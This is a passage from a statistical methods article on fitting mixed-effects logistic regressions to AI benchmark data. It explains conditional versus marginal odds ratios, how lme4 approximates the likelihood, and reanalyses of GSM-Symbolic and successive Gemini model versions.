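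Overlap can also be indirect, through other models that were given both tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses this indirect overlap to compare models across many years. Benchmarks soon become too easy, so old and new models often have scores on different ones. The researchers combine many existing results and jointly estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability on one scale. The estimated capabilities rise linearly over time, although the method doesn't use dates. A raw average of each model's available scores could not show this, since newer models tend to be tested on harder benchmarks.

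### The independence condition

Random intercepts give an unbiased correction only if the difficulty of the items is unrelated to which versions answered them. *Robust Privacy-Preserving Models for Cluster-Level Confounding* (2023), which concerns comparisons of transplant providers, explains why this condition often fails in medicine. The standard random-effects model assumes that a provider's quality is independent of its patients' characteristics, but the best providers may attract certain types of patients. In a benchmark, the items correspond to the providers, and easy items may be given more often to older versions.

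If two versions both answer 100 old questions and only the newer version answers 100 additional, harder questions, the shared questions are enough for a fair comparison. However, a model with one random intercept per item assumes that the old and new questions come from the same distribution of difficulty. The newer version's coefficient therefore reflects part of the additional questions' greater difficulty and comes out too low.

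Selection can also happen by accident. A developer may keep only the questions that the previous version failed, or save money by running an expensive version only on the hard part of a benchmark. If a version times out on difficult items and the analyst deletes those rows, the version is in effect scored on an easier test. De Boeck and colleagues point out that deleting the rows for missing answers treats them as "missing at random". Under this assumption, whether an answer is missing can depend on the recorded answers, so a testing program may choose the next item from a version's earlier results, but it can't depend on difficulty in ways that can't be inferred from the recorded answers.

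One remedy is to compare versions only within items. According to *Fixed Effects and the Generalized Mundlak Estimator* (2018), most such approaches assume that individuals with the same characteristics are comparable within a cluster. Here, the cluster is an item and the individuals are the versions that answered it. This comparison requires no assumption about how difficulty relates to the choice of items.

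Giving each item a fixed coefficient in an ordinary logistic regression would achieve this, but it exaggerates the differences between versions, as in the invented data where it doubled the log-odds gap. Conditional logistic regression avoids the problem by eliminating the item coefficients. Take an item that exactly one of versions A and B got right. If *a* and *b* are the log-odds of the two versions on an item of average difficulty and *w* is the ease of this item, then

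odds that it was B rather than A = e^(*b*+*w*) / e^(*a*+*w*) = e^(*b*−*a*)

The ease of the item cancels out, whatever it was. In the invented data, this gives an odds ratio of 2 instead of 4.

The drawback is that items on which all versions agree contribute nothing. The six Gemini versions made only 25 errors between them on the vocabulary test, so at least 159 of its 184 items would drop out. An item that only one version answered would also drop out, as it should for the 100 additional questions in the example above. The method also does not estimate item difficulty, so it cannot predict accuracy.

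Conditional logistic regression still assumes that the answers are independent given the item and the version. *Analysis of 1:1 Matched Cohort Studies and Twin Studies* (2012) constructs an example that violates an independence assumption shared by this method and mixed models. The true odds ratio is 0.97, but the conditional logistic regression estimate converges to 1.35. The mixed model's estimates were also biased in simulated samples.

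An analyst who wants to keep all the items can model the selection instead. *Robust Privacy-Preserving Models for Cluster-Level Confounding* also describes correlated random effects, which extend the random-effects model by allowing a specific form of correlation between the random effects and the other variables. For a benchmark that adds harder questions over time, a simple way to start is to give each batch of questions its own fixed coefficient. The random intercepts then only have to be unrelated to the choice of items within a batch. This is probably the most practical solution when the analyst knows how the items were selected.

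### Different items in each condition

Psychologists often deliberately use different items in different conditions. In *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli across conditions*, He and Lee (2022) examined experiments in which each participant responds under every condition but each item appears in only one. They found this design in 25 of the 145 papers that a leading psychology journal published in 2021. None of the 25 papers addressed whether the items might vary more in one condition than in another.

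In He and Lee's example, 26 people judged whether words for bugs and fruit matched the adjective "good". A model with a single item variance for both categories estimated that variance as 0.22. When He and Lee gave each category its own variance, the estimates were 0.05 for bugs and 0.75 for fruit. The difference between the categories grew from 1.44 to 1.67 in log-odds, and its standard error from 0.31 to 0.37.

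They then simulated 5,000 experiments for each of 48 combinations of sample size, effect size and item variance. Both mixed models kept false positives fairly close to the intended 5%, with rates of 5.5% to 8.5% for the model with a single variance and 4.8% to 7.1% for the model with separate variances. An ANOVA on each participant's average, which ignores variation between items, gave false positives in 11% to 32% of experiments.

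The main benefit of separate variances was a better chance of detecting real effects. With 25 participants, 24 items per condition, a true effect of 0.5 and true variances of 0.05 and 0.75, the usual significance test detected the effect 49% of the time with separate variances and 37% with a single variance. When the true variances were equal, the rates were almost the same, at 62% with separate variances and 64% with a single one.

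This is relevant to benchmark comparisons between kinds of question, such as algebra in words and algebra in pictures, where every version takes both but the items differ. It is less helpful when each version takes a new edition of a benchmark. He and Lee's simulated items had the same average ease in both conditions, apart from the effect they were trying to detect. Separate variances can improve the estimate of uncertainty, but they cannot be used to distinguish a harder edition from a weaker version. Making that distinction requires shared items or other versions that took both editions.

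### Nine tests are few

With 428 items, we can estimate the variance between items reasonably well, but the variance between tests is much less certain because there are only nine tests. Even if we knew the exact difficulty of each test, and test difficulties followed a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval around the between-test variance of 2.56 would run from about 1.2 to 9.4. With the other two variances held fixed, the share of variance due to tests could be anywhere from 15% to 59%, so the 28% is a rough figure.

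The standard deviation between groups can be estimated very imprecisely when there are few groups. In a JuliaStats example with strength measurements of a chemical paste from ten deliveries, the estimated standard deviation between deliveries was 1.10, with a confidence interval from 0 to 2.95. In 10,000 data sets simulated from the fitted model, the estimate was zero more than a third of the time. JuliaStats suggests that six groups is about the minimum for a sensible estimate. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, report customary minimums of five to eight in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology. They knew of no systematic analysis behind any of these thresholds that examined the effects researchers usually care about.

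A poor estimate of the test variance does little harm to the comparison of versions. Oberpriller and colleagues simulated the effect of temperature on plant height across two to eight mountains. When the mountains differed only in average height, treating them as fixed or random changed neither the false positive rate nor the chance of detecting the effect. Gomes simulated 90,000 data sets with three, five or ten sites and found no noticeable bias in the fixed effects, although the models underestimated the variance between sites. Both studies used continuous outcomes, so they are only indirect evidence about right and wrong answers. But the Gemini study has results for every version on every test, which makes the comparison even less sensitive to the test variance.

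Oberpriller and colleagues recommend starting with random effects regardless of the number of groups, and switching to fixed effects if the software reports a singular fit, which usually means that it has estimated a variance as zero. This seems reasonable for mountains that are interchangeable. The nine Gemini tests are not, since Galatzer-Levy and colleagues chose them to represent particular abilities and draw conclusions about those abilities by name. Vocabulary is also so much easier than the rest that a normal distribution fits badly. Fixed effects are probably the better choice here:

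`glmer(correct ~ version + test + (1 | item), family = binomial)`

Using fixed test effects replaces one variance with eight coefficients, which 2,568 answers are enough to estimate. The version coefficients should barely change. The intercept now refers to 1.5 Flash on an average item of one particular test, so its standard error no longer includes uncertainty about how hard an average test is. In an incomplete design, where some versions did not take every test, fixed effects also allow a test's difficulty to be related to which versions took it.

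The main reason to keep the random intercept is that it lets the model predict performance on a tenth test. With only nine tests, though, that prediction is very imprecise. Based on the published estimates, the chance that 1.5 Flash answers an average item correctly in a new test could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 98%, and the range would be wider if it included the uncertainty in those estimates.

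## From odds ratios to differences in accuracy

In the fitted regression, Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds of answering an item correctly are 51.92 times those of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The ratio calculated from the raw scores is only 9.4. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 284 of the 428 items right and 144 wrong, for odds of 1.97, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 406 right and 22 wrong, for odds of 18.45. The regression's 51.92 is a *conditional odds ratio*, which compares the two versions on the same item, with its difficulty held fixed. The 9.4 is a *marginal odds ratio*, which compares their accuracies after averaging over all the items.

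### Averaging an easy item and a hard one

Suppose version B has nine times the odds of version A on every item, and a benchmark consists of one hard item and one easy one:

| | Hard item | Easy item | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Version B | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Odds ratio | 9 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Difference in points | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Both versions take both items, so there is no confounding. Even so, the odds ratio is 9 on each item but (70/30)/(30/70), or 5.4, for the averages. The gap depends on how much the items differ in difficulty. If A's chances were 1.2% and 90%, B's would be 10% and 98.8%, and the odds ratio for the averages would be 1.4. If the items were equally difficult, the odds ratio for the averages would also be 9.

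Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, explain why averaging always moves the odds ratio towards 1. If A has a chance *x* of solving an item, B's chance is 9*x*/(1+8*x*), a curve that rises steeply and then flattens as *x* increases. At A's average of 30%, the curve gives 79% for B. But B's average lies halfway along the straight line between two points on the curve, and that line runs below the curve, at 70%. The same happens for any odds ratio above 1 and any mixture of difficulties. For ratios below 1, the curve bends the other way and the line runs above it.

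A difference in accuracy doesn't have this problem, because the average of the differences on individual items always equals the difference between the averages. Statisticians call the difference in accuracy *collapsible* and the odds ratio *noncollapsible*.

In Daniel and colleagues' example of a randomised trial, the treatment multiplies every patient's odds by 10, but the marginal odds ratio is about 1.6 because the patients differ enormously. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) gives a milder example, with two groups of equal size whose chances without treatment are 50% and 91%. The treatment multiplies the odds by 5 in each group and by 4.1 overall.

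### The attenuation formula

When the random intercepts follow a normal distribution, there is a simple approximation. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, restate it from a 1988 paper by Zeger, Liang and Albert:

marginal β ≈ conditional β / √(1 + 0.346σ²)

Here σ² is the summed variance of the random intercepts, and 0.346 is the square of 16√3/(15π) ≈ 0.588. The logistic curve, which turns log-odds into a probability, almost matches the probability that a standard normal draw falls below 0.588 times the log-odds. The random intercepts add normal noise to that draw, raising its variance from 1 to 1 + 0.346σ². Dividing the log-odds by the new standard deviation gives the formula.

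For the Gemini study, σ² is 2.56 + 3.37 = 5.93, so √(1 + 0.346σ²) is 1.75. Dividing the log odds ratio of 3.95 by 1.75 gives 2.26, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 9.6, very close to the raw odds ratio of 9.4.

Some of this agreement is luck. Averaging over the random intercepts numerically, without the approximation, gives 10.2. The raw figure depends heavily on the 184 vocabulary items and would be about 17 if each of the nine tests counted equally. Still, the calculation shows that variation in difficulty is enough to explain a fall from 52 to about 10.

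The formula tends to be less accurate when σ² is large. In *Logistic Regression*, Mood simulated data with a true coefficient of 1 and then left out an unrelated variable. When that variable contributed a variance of 1, the average estimate was 0.84, and the formula gives 0.86. With a variance of 4, the average was 0.61, and the formula gives 0.65.

### The same item or two different ones

Both Gemini odds ratios are correct, but they describe different comparisons. If 1.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro are given the same randomly chosen item and exactly one of them gets it right, the regression estimates the odds that it was 3.1 Pro at 52 to 1. If each version is given its own randomly chosen item and exactly one is right, the odds that it was 3.1 Pro are only 9.4 to 1, because 3.1 Pro will sometimes get a hard item while 1.5 Flash gets an easy one.

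Anyone with the item-by-item answers can also check the conditional figure. 3.1 Pro answered 122 more items correctly than 1.5 Flash. If the ratio of wins to losses is 52 to 1, there should be about 124 items that only 3.1 Pro got right and two or three that only 1.5 Flash got right. Ten or twelve items that only 1.5 Flash got right would suggest that the regression exaggerates the improvement on individual items, perhaps because some items suit the older version.

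The conditional odds ratio and the item's starting probability are more useful to someone with a particular kind of problem of roughly known difficulty, but someone who will give a version a broad mixture of questions needs the averages. Mood similarly distinguishes the effect for an individual from the effect across a population, and considers neither "wrong".

### Models with different random effects

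A conditional odds ratio is conditional on whatever the model includes, so changing the random effects changes its meaning. A logistic regression on the Gemini data with no random effects would give an odds ratio of 9.4. Adding a random intercept for the test would raise it to roughly 15, based on the attenuation formula with only the item variance of 3.37. Adding one for the item as well gives 52. All three models are fitted to the same answers, so the increase does not mean that controlling for difficulty has uncovered a hidden improvement.

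Mood explains the change through the hidden continuous score behind each answer, whose residual variance the logistic model fixes at 3.29. Without random effects, the residual includes differences in item difficulty, so the model shrinks the whole scale, including the coefficients, to keep the variance at 3.29. Random effects take those differences out of the residual, so the scale shrinks less and the same improvement has a larger coefficient. In one of Mood's examples with artificial data, adding sex to a model of who goes to university raised the odds ratio for IQ from 2.24 to 2.69, even though sex and IQ were uncorrelated.

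Standard errors change scale too. For 3.1 Pro against 1.5 Flash, the raw log odds ratio has a standard error of about 0.24 if we treat the two sets of answers as independent, while the mixed model's estimate has a standard error of 0.34. The mixed model still gives stronger evidence of a difference, because its estimate is 11.6 standard errors from zero and the raw estimate is only 9.3. Daniel and colleagues describe the same pattern in medical trials, where adjusting for patient characteristics increases both the standard error and the power to detect an effect.

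Comparing odds ratios between studies is difficult for the same reason. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) reports an odds ratio of 179.86 between questions about a species' taxonomy and questions about its extinction-risk category. The random intercept for species has a variance of only 0.127, so averaging over species would lower the ratio to about 160, whereas the Gemini ratio falls by a factor of more than five. An odds ratio from a mixed model is therefore hard to interpret unless the random-effect variances are reported with it.

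### What counts as a large gain

For two of the Gemini tests, percentage points and log-odds give very different pictures of the improvement:

| | Vocabulary | Pattern completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 176 of 184 (95.7%) | 13 of 45 (28.9%) |
| 3.1 Pro | 183 of 184 (99.5%) | 36 of 45 (80.0%) |
| Gain in percentage points | 3.8 | 51.1 |
| Gain in log-odds | 2.12 | 2.29 |
| Net reduction in errors | 88% | 72% |

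Accuracy rose over thirteen times as many percentage points on pattern completion as on vocabulary. The two gains are close in log-odds, and vocabulary had a larger share of its errors removed.

For someone asking single questions, the difference in percentage points is probably the most useful measure, since 3.8 points means about four fewer mistakes per hundred questions. But small gains near 100% can matter a great deal when one mistake spoils the result. If a task requires twenty correct definitions in a row and errors are independent, the chance of completing it rises from 41% with 1.5 Flash to 90% with 3.1 Pro.

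The log-odds comparison is also sensitive to small changes in the score. One more vocabulary error by 3.1 Pro would have reduced the gain from 2.12 to 1.42, and a perfect score would have made it infinite. Both gains are also marginal, meaning that they average over the items within a test. A test whose items vary widely in difficulty will show a smaller gain than one whose items are similarly difficult, even if the log-odds shift on each item is the same. Lucky guesses distort the comparison further. We therefore can't conclude from gains of 2.12 and 2.29 that the two abilities improved equally.

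### Reporting average accuracies

To estimate how many more questions a new version will answer correctly, a reader needs the accuracy of both versions and the difference between them. Setting the random intercepts to zero, as in the earlier predictions, gives the probability of a correct answer on an average item in an average test, which differs from average accuracy over all items. If a version almost always solves the average item, its average accuracy will be lower than that probability, because hard items lower the average much more than easy items can raise it.

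The correct procedure converts first and averages afterwards. For each version, take the intercept plus the version's coefficient, add every possible value of the random intercepts, convert each sum to a probability, and average the probabilities, giving each the weight that the normal distribution assigns to it. The test and item intercepts are independent and enter only as a sum, so one normal distribution with variance 5.93 covers both. In R, the calculation for 3.1 Pro is:

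```
integrate(function(x) plogis(0.56 + 3.95 + x) *
            dnorm(x, sd = sqrt(5.93)), -Inf, Inf)
```

The function `plogis` converts log-odds to probabilities, and `dnorm` supplies the weights. Leaving out the 3.95 gives the figure for 1.5 Flash. The next table compares the results for all six versions with the shortcut and with two averages of the raw scores:

| Version | Intercepts set to zero | Averaged over intercepts | Mean of nine test scores | All 428 items |
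|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 63.6% | 57.4% | 52.4% | 66.4% |
| 1.5 Pro | 74.6% | 64.1% | 61.7% | 71.5% |
| 2.5 Flash | 90.5% | 77.4% | 76.5% | 82.0% |
| 2.5 Pro | 94.7% | 83.1% | 85.7% | 86.7% |
| 3.0 Flash | 98.3% | 90.9% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 94.9% |

The shortcut gives 3.1 Pro an error rate of 1.1%, whereas the model's average is 6.8%. It also puts the latest improvement, from 3.0 Flash to 3.1 Pro, at less than one point instead of 2.3. The total gain from the first version to the last is still almost right, at 35 points instead of 36, because the shortcut overstates the accuracy of both versions by similar amounts.

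Pavlou and colleagues tested the shortcut on simulated patients. They fitted models to samples of 1,000 patients from 20 medical centres and predicted outcomes in the remaining centres. When the centre accounted for 30% of the variance on the hidden scale, the shortcut's predictions were too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.79, where 1 is ideal. Averaging over the random intercepts gave a slope of 0.98. In the Gemini model, tests and items together account for 64% of the variance, so the shortcut should do worse there.

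### Accuracy on which questions?

*New Report*, in which the US standards institute NIST announced the work by Keller and colleagues, defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark and *generalised accuracy* as performance on the wider population of similar questions. The average over the random intercepts estimates generalised accuracy.

For 1.5 Flash, the mixed model and the simple average give estimates of generalised accuracy that differ by nine points, although according to NIST the two are similar when the mixed model is well specified. The mixed model's estimate is for a population in which no single test dominates, whereas the easy vocabulary test dominates the actual benchmark. The mean of the nine test scores is closer to the mixed model's estimate, within about five points for every version. The remaining differences may be partly because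 a normal distribution fits the nine tests badly.

For new items in the same nine tests, the analyst should keep each test's estimated effect, average over the item intercepts only, and combine the nine results with whatever weights suit the purpose. For the same 428 items, the regression would only reproduce the raw scores of 66.4% and 94.9%, apart from small approximation errors. This is because maximum likelihood sets the coefficients so that each version's expected total, averaged over the plausible difficulties of the items it answered, equals its actual total.

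The difference in accuracy needs its own confidence interval, because it depends on the intercept and the variances as well as the version's coefficient. The parametric bootstrap is a good way to get one. The software simulates a new set of answers from the fitted model, refits the model to them, recalculates the difference in accuracy, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. As Ly and colleagues explain, lme4 can do this for any quantity calculated from a fitted model, though it is slow.

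The interval for the accuracy gain on new tests would be wide because we are uncertain how hard an average test is, which hardly affects the odds ratio. The 95% confidence interval for the Gemini intercept runs from about −0.56 to 1.68. If we use the attenuation formula and hold everything else fixed, the gain from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro would be about 45 percentage points at the lower end of that interval and 24 at the upper end.

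## Fitting the model and testing differences

Software fits the Gemini model by maximum likelihood, searching for the intercept, the five version shifts and the two variances that make the 2,568 observed answers most probable. A plain logistic regression is simple to fit because the probability of all the answers is the product of one probability per answer. Random intercepts make fitting harder because nobody observes how easy an item is.

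### Averaging over unknown difficulty

Take an item in an average test that all six versions fail. If we knew its ease *w*, the probability of this result would be the product of the six failure probabilities. Since we don't, we have to average the product over every possible *w*:

probability of six failures = ∫ (1−*p*_1)(1−*p*_2)…(1−*p*_6) φ(*w*) d*w*

Each *p* depends on *w*, and φ is the normal density with mean zero and variance σ²_item, which is 3.37 in the fitted model.

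This integral has no closed form because it multiplies logistic curves by a normal curve. For continuous outcomes such as reaction times, the model multiplies only normal curves, and the result is another normal curve whose area we know. All the items in a test also share a test intercept, so the full likelihood is an integral over 437 unknown intercepts at once.

By default, lme4 uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the difficult curve with a normal one. As Ly and colleagues describe it, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

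1. Pick trial values for the version coefficients and the variances.
2. Find the test and item intercepts that are most probable given those values and the answers. These are the conditional modes.
3. Measure how sharply the curve bends at that peak, and substitute a normal curve with the same height and bend. Its area is the approximate likelihood.
4. Adjust the trial values and repeat until the likelihood stops rising.

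For the item that every version fails, the peak is at *w* = −4.37 and the Laplace approximation gives a probability of 0.573%. Adding up the area numerically gives 0.586%, so the approximation is about 2% too low. For an item that every version gets right, the approximation is 0.4% too low.

Adaptive Gauss-Hermite quadrature is more accurate than the Laplace approximation because it evaluates the curve at several points instead of only at the peak. With a single point, the two methods are the same. The five-point rule uses the peak and the points 1.36 and 2.86 standard deviations to either side, with weights of 0.533, 0.222 and 0.011. The method is adaptive because it centres the points on each item's own peak and spaces them according to the peak's width. For the item that every version fails, using five points instead of one reduces the error from 2% to about 0.04%.

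The difference can matter when each group has few answers. Ly and colleagues give the example of a toenail infection trial with about 6.5 yes/no observations per patient, where only quadrature gives reliable results. The Gemini data have a similar number of answers per item, so the approximation is worth checking even though the two examples above look reassuring.

lme4 offers quadrature only for models with a single random intercept term. With one term, the likelihood splits into a separate one-dimensional integral for each item. The likelihood generally doesn't split this way with several terms, and a grid of five values for each of 437 intercepts would have 5^437 points. Nesting allows some shortcuts, but lme4 does not use them, so the model with random intercepts for both test and item must be fitted with the Laplace approximation.

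Treating the nine tests as fixed effects, which is probably the better choice anyway, leaves only the item intercept and makes quadrature available:

`glmer(correct ~ version + test + (1 | item), family = binomial, nAGQ = 10)`

If the version coefficients barely change when `nAGQ` goes from 1 to 10, the Laplace approximation was good enough.

### Warnings and infinite estimates

After the search ends, lme4 checks whether the likelihood is flat at the stopping point, as it should be at a peak. If the slope is above a small tolerance, lme4 prints a convergence warning. Analysts usually then run `allFit()`, which repeats the fit with every available search algorithm. If the algorithms all reach the same coefficients, the estimates are probably fine.

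The standard errors may still be wrong, because a standard error depends on how sharply the likelihood curves at its peak, which is harder to calculate than the peak's location. Długosz and colleagues got warnings for eight fits in their reanalysis of GSM-Symbolic, five of them for Google's Gemma 2 2B. With the original prompt, estimates of that model's coefficient from five algorithms were all between −0.32 and −0.31. The effect was significant in the standard test, but a bootstrap gave *p* = .32.

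Another common message is that the fit is singular. Ly and colleagues give an example using data on cattle disease in 15 herds, where the estimated variance between herds fell to zero when they added a random effect for each observation. Removing the herd term would leave the likelihood unchanged, but keeping it gives more cautious confidence intervals, at least with methods that account for values further from the estimate. Similarly, an estimated variance of zero between the nine Gemini tests would not prove that the tests were equally hard.

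Separation is a more serious problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 18 digit-matching items correctly, and 1.5 Flash answered 12 correctly. The basic model can still be fitted, because it gives each version one shift for the whole benchmark and every version fails at least one item. But if the analyst adds a fixed coefficient for each combination of version and test, the coefficient for 2.5 Pro on digit matching has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. The same is true of a fixed coefficient for an item that every version fails.

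The software eventually stops iterating and reports a large coefficient with an enormous standard error. In a plain logistic regression on these 36 answers, the standard error is in the thousands, so the *p*-value is close to 1. An analyst who read only the *p*-value would conclude that 18 out of 18 is no better than 12 out of 18. This problem would occur repeatedly, because four Gemini tests have at least two versions with perfect scores.

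### What priors add

A Bayesian analysis avoids infinite estimates by giving every coefficient a prior distribution that makes extreme values improbable. These priors constrain the version coefficients much as the random-intercept distribution already constrains the item effects.

When a score is perfect, the prior strongly influences the result. Suppose we estimate the log-odds of a correct answer from 18 successes in 18 attempts, using a normal prior centred on zero. The most probable accuracy is 89% if the prior's standard deviation is 1, and 97% if it is 2.5. The data rule out low accuracies but can't distinguish between error rates of 11%, 3% and zero.

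*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework and software package for AI evaluations, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. The software draws thousands of plausible combinations of all the unknowns instead of approximating the integral. It runs four separate chains of draws, and the analyst checks that they agree. The spread of the draws measures the uncertainty of any quantity, including a difference in accuracy.

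In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions with an estimated accuracy of 47% and 6,768 reasoning questions with an estimated accuracy of 84%. A plain average over all the questions would be 78% because most of them are reasoning questions, but the statistical model's estimate of overall performance was halfway between the two domains. The Gemini vocabulary test has the same imbalance.

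Their second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. The statistical model has terms for domains and subdomains but none for individual questions, so it does not use the fact that both language models answered the same questions. Its prior for the spread between language models has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which favors small differences. That would be a poor choice for the Gemini versions, which span 3.95 in log-odds.

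Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework especially for small samples, with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. They illustrate it with GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, running each task ten times. They estimated that more reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. Because the data set has only ten attempts per task but 11,650 observations in total, the example shows that the method can share information among many small groups. They did not use simulations to test its accuracy when the whole data set is small.

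Repeated runs also need care in the GAIA data, because the language models mostly passed a task every time or failed it every time. A statistical model that let the success probability vary between sets of attempts fitted much better than one that did not. The extra term for each combination of chatbot and sentence, suggested earlier for the grammar study, would address the same problem.

### Wald, likelihood-ratio and bootstrap tests

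The *p*-values that lme4 prints come from Wald tests, which divide the estimate by its standard error and compare the result with a standard normal distribution. A Wald test needs only one fit, but it assumes that the likelihood is shaped like a normal curve around its peak, so it fails badly under separation.

A likelihood-ratio test compares the fit of the model with and without the effect. If the effect is absent, twice the difference in log-likelihood approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. If we ignore that both scores come from the same items, the digit-matching scores of 18 and 12 out of 18 give a statistic of 9.5 and a *p*-value of .002. The test still works with the infinite coefficient because the likelihood levels off at a finite value. When testing whether a variance is zero, the usual *p*-value is too large because a variance can't be negative.

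The parametric bootstrap described earlier simulates answers from the fitted model, so it relies on the model's assumptions. Another kind of bootstrap resamples the real data by drawing items with replacement and keeping all the answers to each item together. Ly and colleagues describe Wald confidence intervals as the fastest and least accurate. Likelihood-based intervals are better, and the parametric bootstrap is slower but more accurate.

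The choice matters for effects close to the significance threshold, of which GSM-Symbolic has several, but hardly at all for a large effect such as the 3.95 between 1.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro.

### GSM-Symbolic reanalysed

In their reanalysis of the GSM-Symbolic study, Długosz and colleagues gave the 100 original mathematics problems and the 50 variants of each to 20 models, all with openly available weights and between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They fitted a separate regression for every model:

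`correct ~ variant + (1 | template)`

The variable `variant` is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version of it, and `template` identifies the underlying problem. For the tests, the model was refitted to each of 2,000 samples of 100 templates drawn with replacement. The *p*-value is twice the share of estimates on the less common side of zero.

The table lists the eight models with a significant drop. Its last column comes from a second regression that also includes the size of the numbers in the question.

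| Model | Original | Variants | Odds ratio | With number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 (*p* < .001) | 0.31 (*p* < .001) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 (*p* = .013) | 0.59 (*p* = .24) |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 (*p* = .024) | 0.40 (*p* = .013) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 (*p* = .025) | 0.66 (*p* = .21) |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 (*p* = .026) | 0.45 (*p* = .013) |
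| gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 (*p* = .030) | 0.49 (*p* = .081) |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 (*p* = .042) | 0.49 (*p* = .046) |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 (*p* = .043) | 0.58 (*p* = .13) |

Długosz and colleagues added number size to the regression because the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what the original study had claimed. They summed the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, which roughly counts digits. Larger numbers significantly lowered accuracy for four of the eight models. After number size was included, the drop in accuracy on variants remained significant for only four models.

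If the drop is no longer significant after adjusting for number size, that is weak evidence that number size explains it. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, so number size may explain much of the effect. For gemma-2b, it moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, but that was enough to raise the *p*-value above .05.

The models also answered four alternative prompts, which asked for differently worded solutions or for Python code. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of these prompts. One of the remaining results, for Phi-3.5-mini with a simple code prompt, had a *p*-value of .0495. Excluding answers whose code did not run properly raised it to .067.

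Wald and bootstrap tests disagreed about significance in 14 of 132 cases. Eleven were significant only with Wald, and five of these came from fits with convergence warnings. In the main comparison, using Wald tests would have raised the count from eight models to ten. The imbalance probably arises because the regression assumes the same drop for every template. If the drop is larger for some templates than others, resampling templates captures this variation, but the Wald standard error does not.

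Długosz and colleagues discarded any bootstrap refit that produced a warning. This was harmless for most models but left only 1,207 of 2,000 refits for gemma-2-2b. If the discarded refits differed systematically from the rest, the *p*-value would be wrong.

The reanalysis undermines the claim that each model's drop is established. It is weaker evidence against a general drop, since 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and accuracy fell by an average of 5.3 percentage points across all 20. However, the 19 drops are not independent evidence, because all the models answered the same 100 originals, which may be slightly easier than their variants. A single regression on all the models' answers would test for a general drop more directly than 20 separate ones.

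### Comparing one version with the next

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues compared every other Gemini version with 1.5 Flash. Both 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro are significantly better than 1.5 Flash, but this doesn't tell us whether they differ from each other, so a buyer choosing between them needs a direct comparison of the two.

The difference between their coefficients is 3.95 − 3.47 = 0.48. Its standard error is

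√(SE_a² + SE_b² − 2 × covariance)

where SE_a and SE_b are the two published standard errors. The covariance is positive because both coefficients use 1.5 Flash as the baseline. If 1.5 Flash was unlucky on some items, both coefficients are too high, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared error. Ignoring the covariance gives a standard error of 0.46, which is too large.

In R, `vcov()` returns the covariances, and the package emmeans calculates any comparison directly. The published Gemini table omits the covariances, but we can approximate the standard error of a difference by hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered eight more items correctly than 3.0 Flash. The odds ratio is e^0.48, or 1.62, so there should be 1.62 items that only 3.1 Pro answered correctly for each one that only 3.0 Flash did. This implies about 21 items for 3.1 Pro and 13 for 3.0 Flash, which gives a standard error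 of roughly √(1/21 + 1/13) = 0.35. The same method gives 0.22 for 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash, which matches the published figure.

| Step | Difference in log-odds | Approximate standard error | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash to 1.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.22 | .018 |
| 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Flash | 1.17 | 0.25 | < .001 |
| 2.5 Flash to 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.26 | .015 |
| 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Flash | 1.15 | 0.32 | < .001 |
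| 3.0 Flash to 3.1 Pro | 0.48 | 0.35 | .17 |

The latest step is not significant on its own.

### Separating generation from tier

The single sequence of versions mixes changes of tier, from Flash to Pro, with changes of generation. Arranging the same coefficients in a grid separates them:

| Generation | Flash | Pro | Pro minus Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2.5 | 1.69 | 2.32 | 0.63 |
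| 3 | 3.47 | 3.95 | 0.48 |

The two generation changes add 1.69 and 1.78 for Flash, and 1.80 and 1.63 for Pro. Within each generation, Pro is about 0.5 higher than Flash. If a new generation adds about 1.7 and Pro adds about 0.5, we would expect small and large steps to alternate, with a gain of about 0.5 from Flash to Pro and about 1.2 (1.7 minus 0.5) from Pro to the next Flash.

An analyst can build this into the formula:

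`correct ~ generation + tier + (1 | test) + (1 | item)`

This replaces five version coefficients with three, two for generations and one for Pro. The three reproduce all the published coefficients to within 0.05, far less than their standard errors. Adding `generation:tier` restores the other two coefficients, and a likelihood-ratio test with two degrees of freedom then checks whether Pro's advantage changes between generations. The published figures show no sign that it does.

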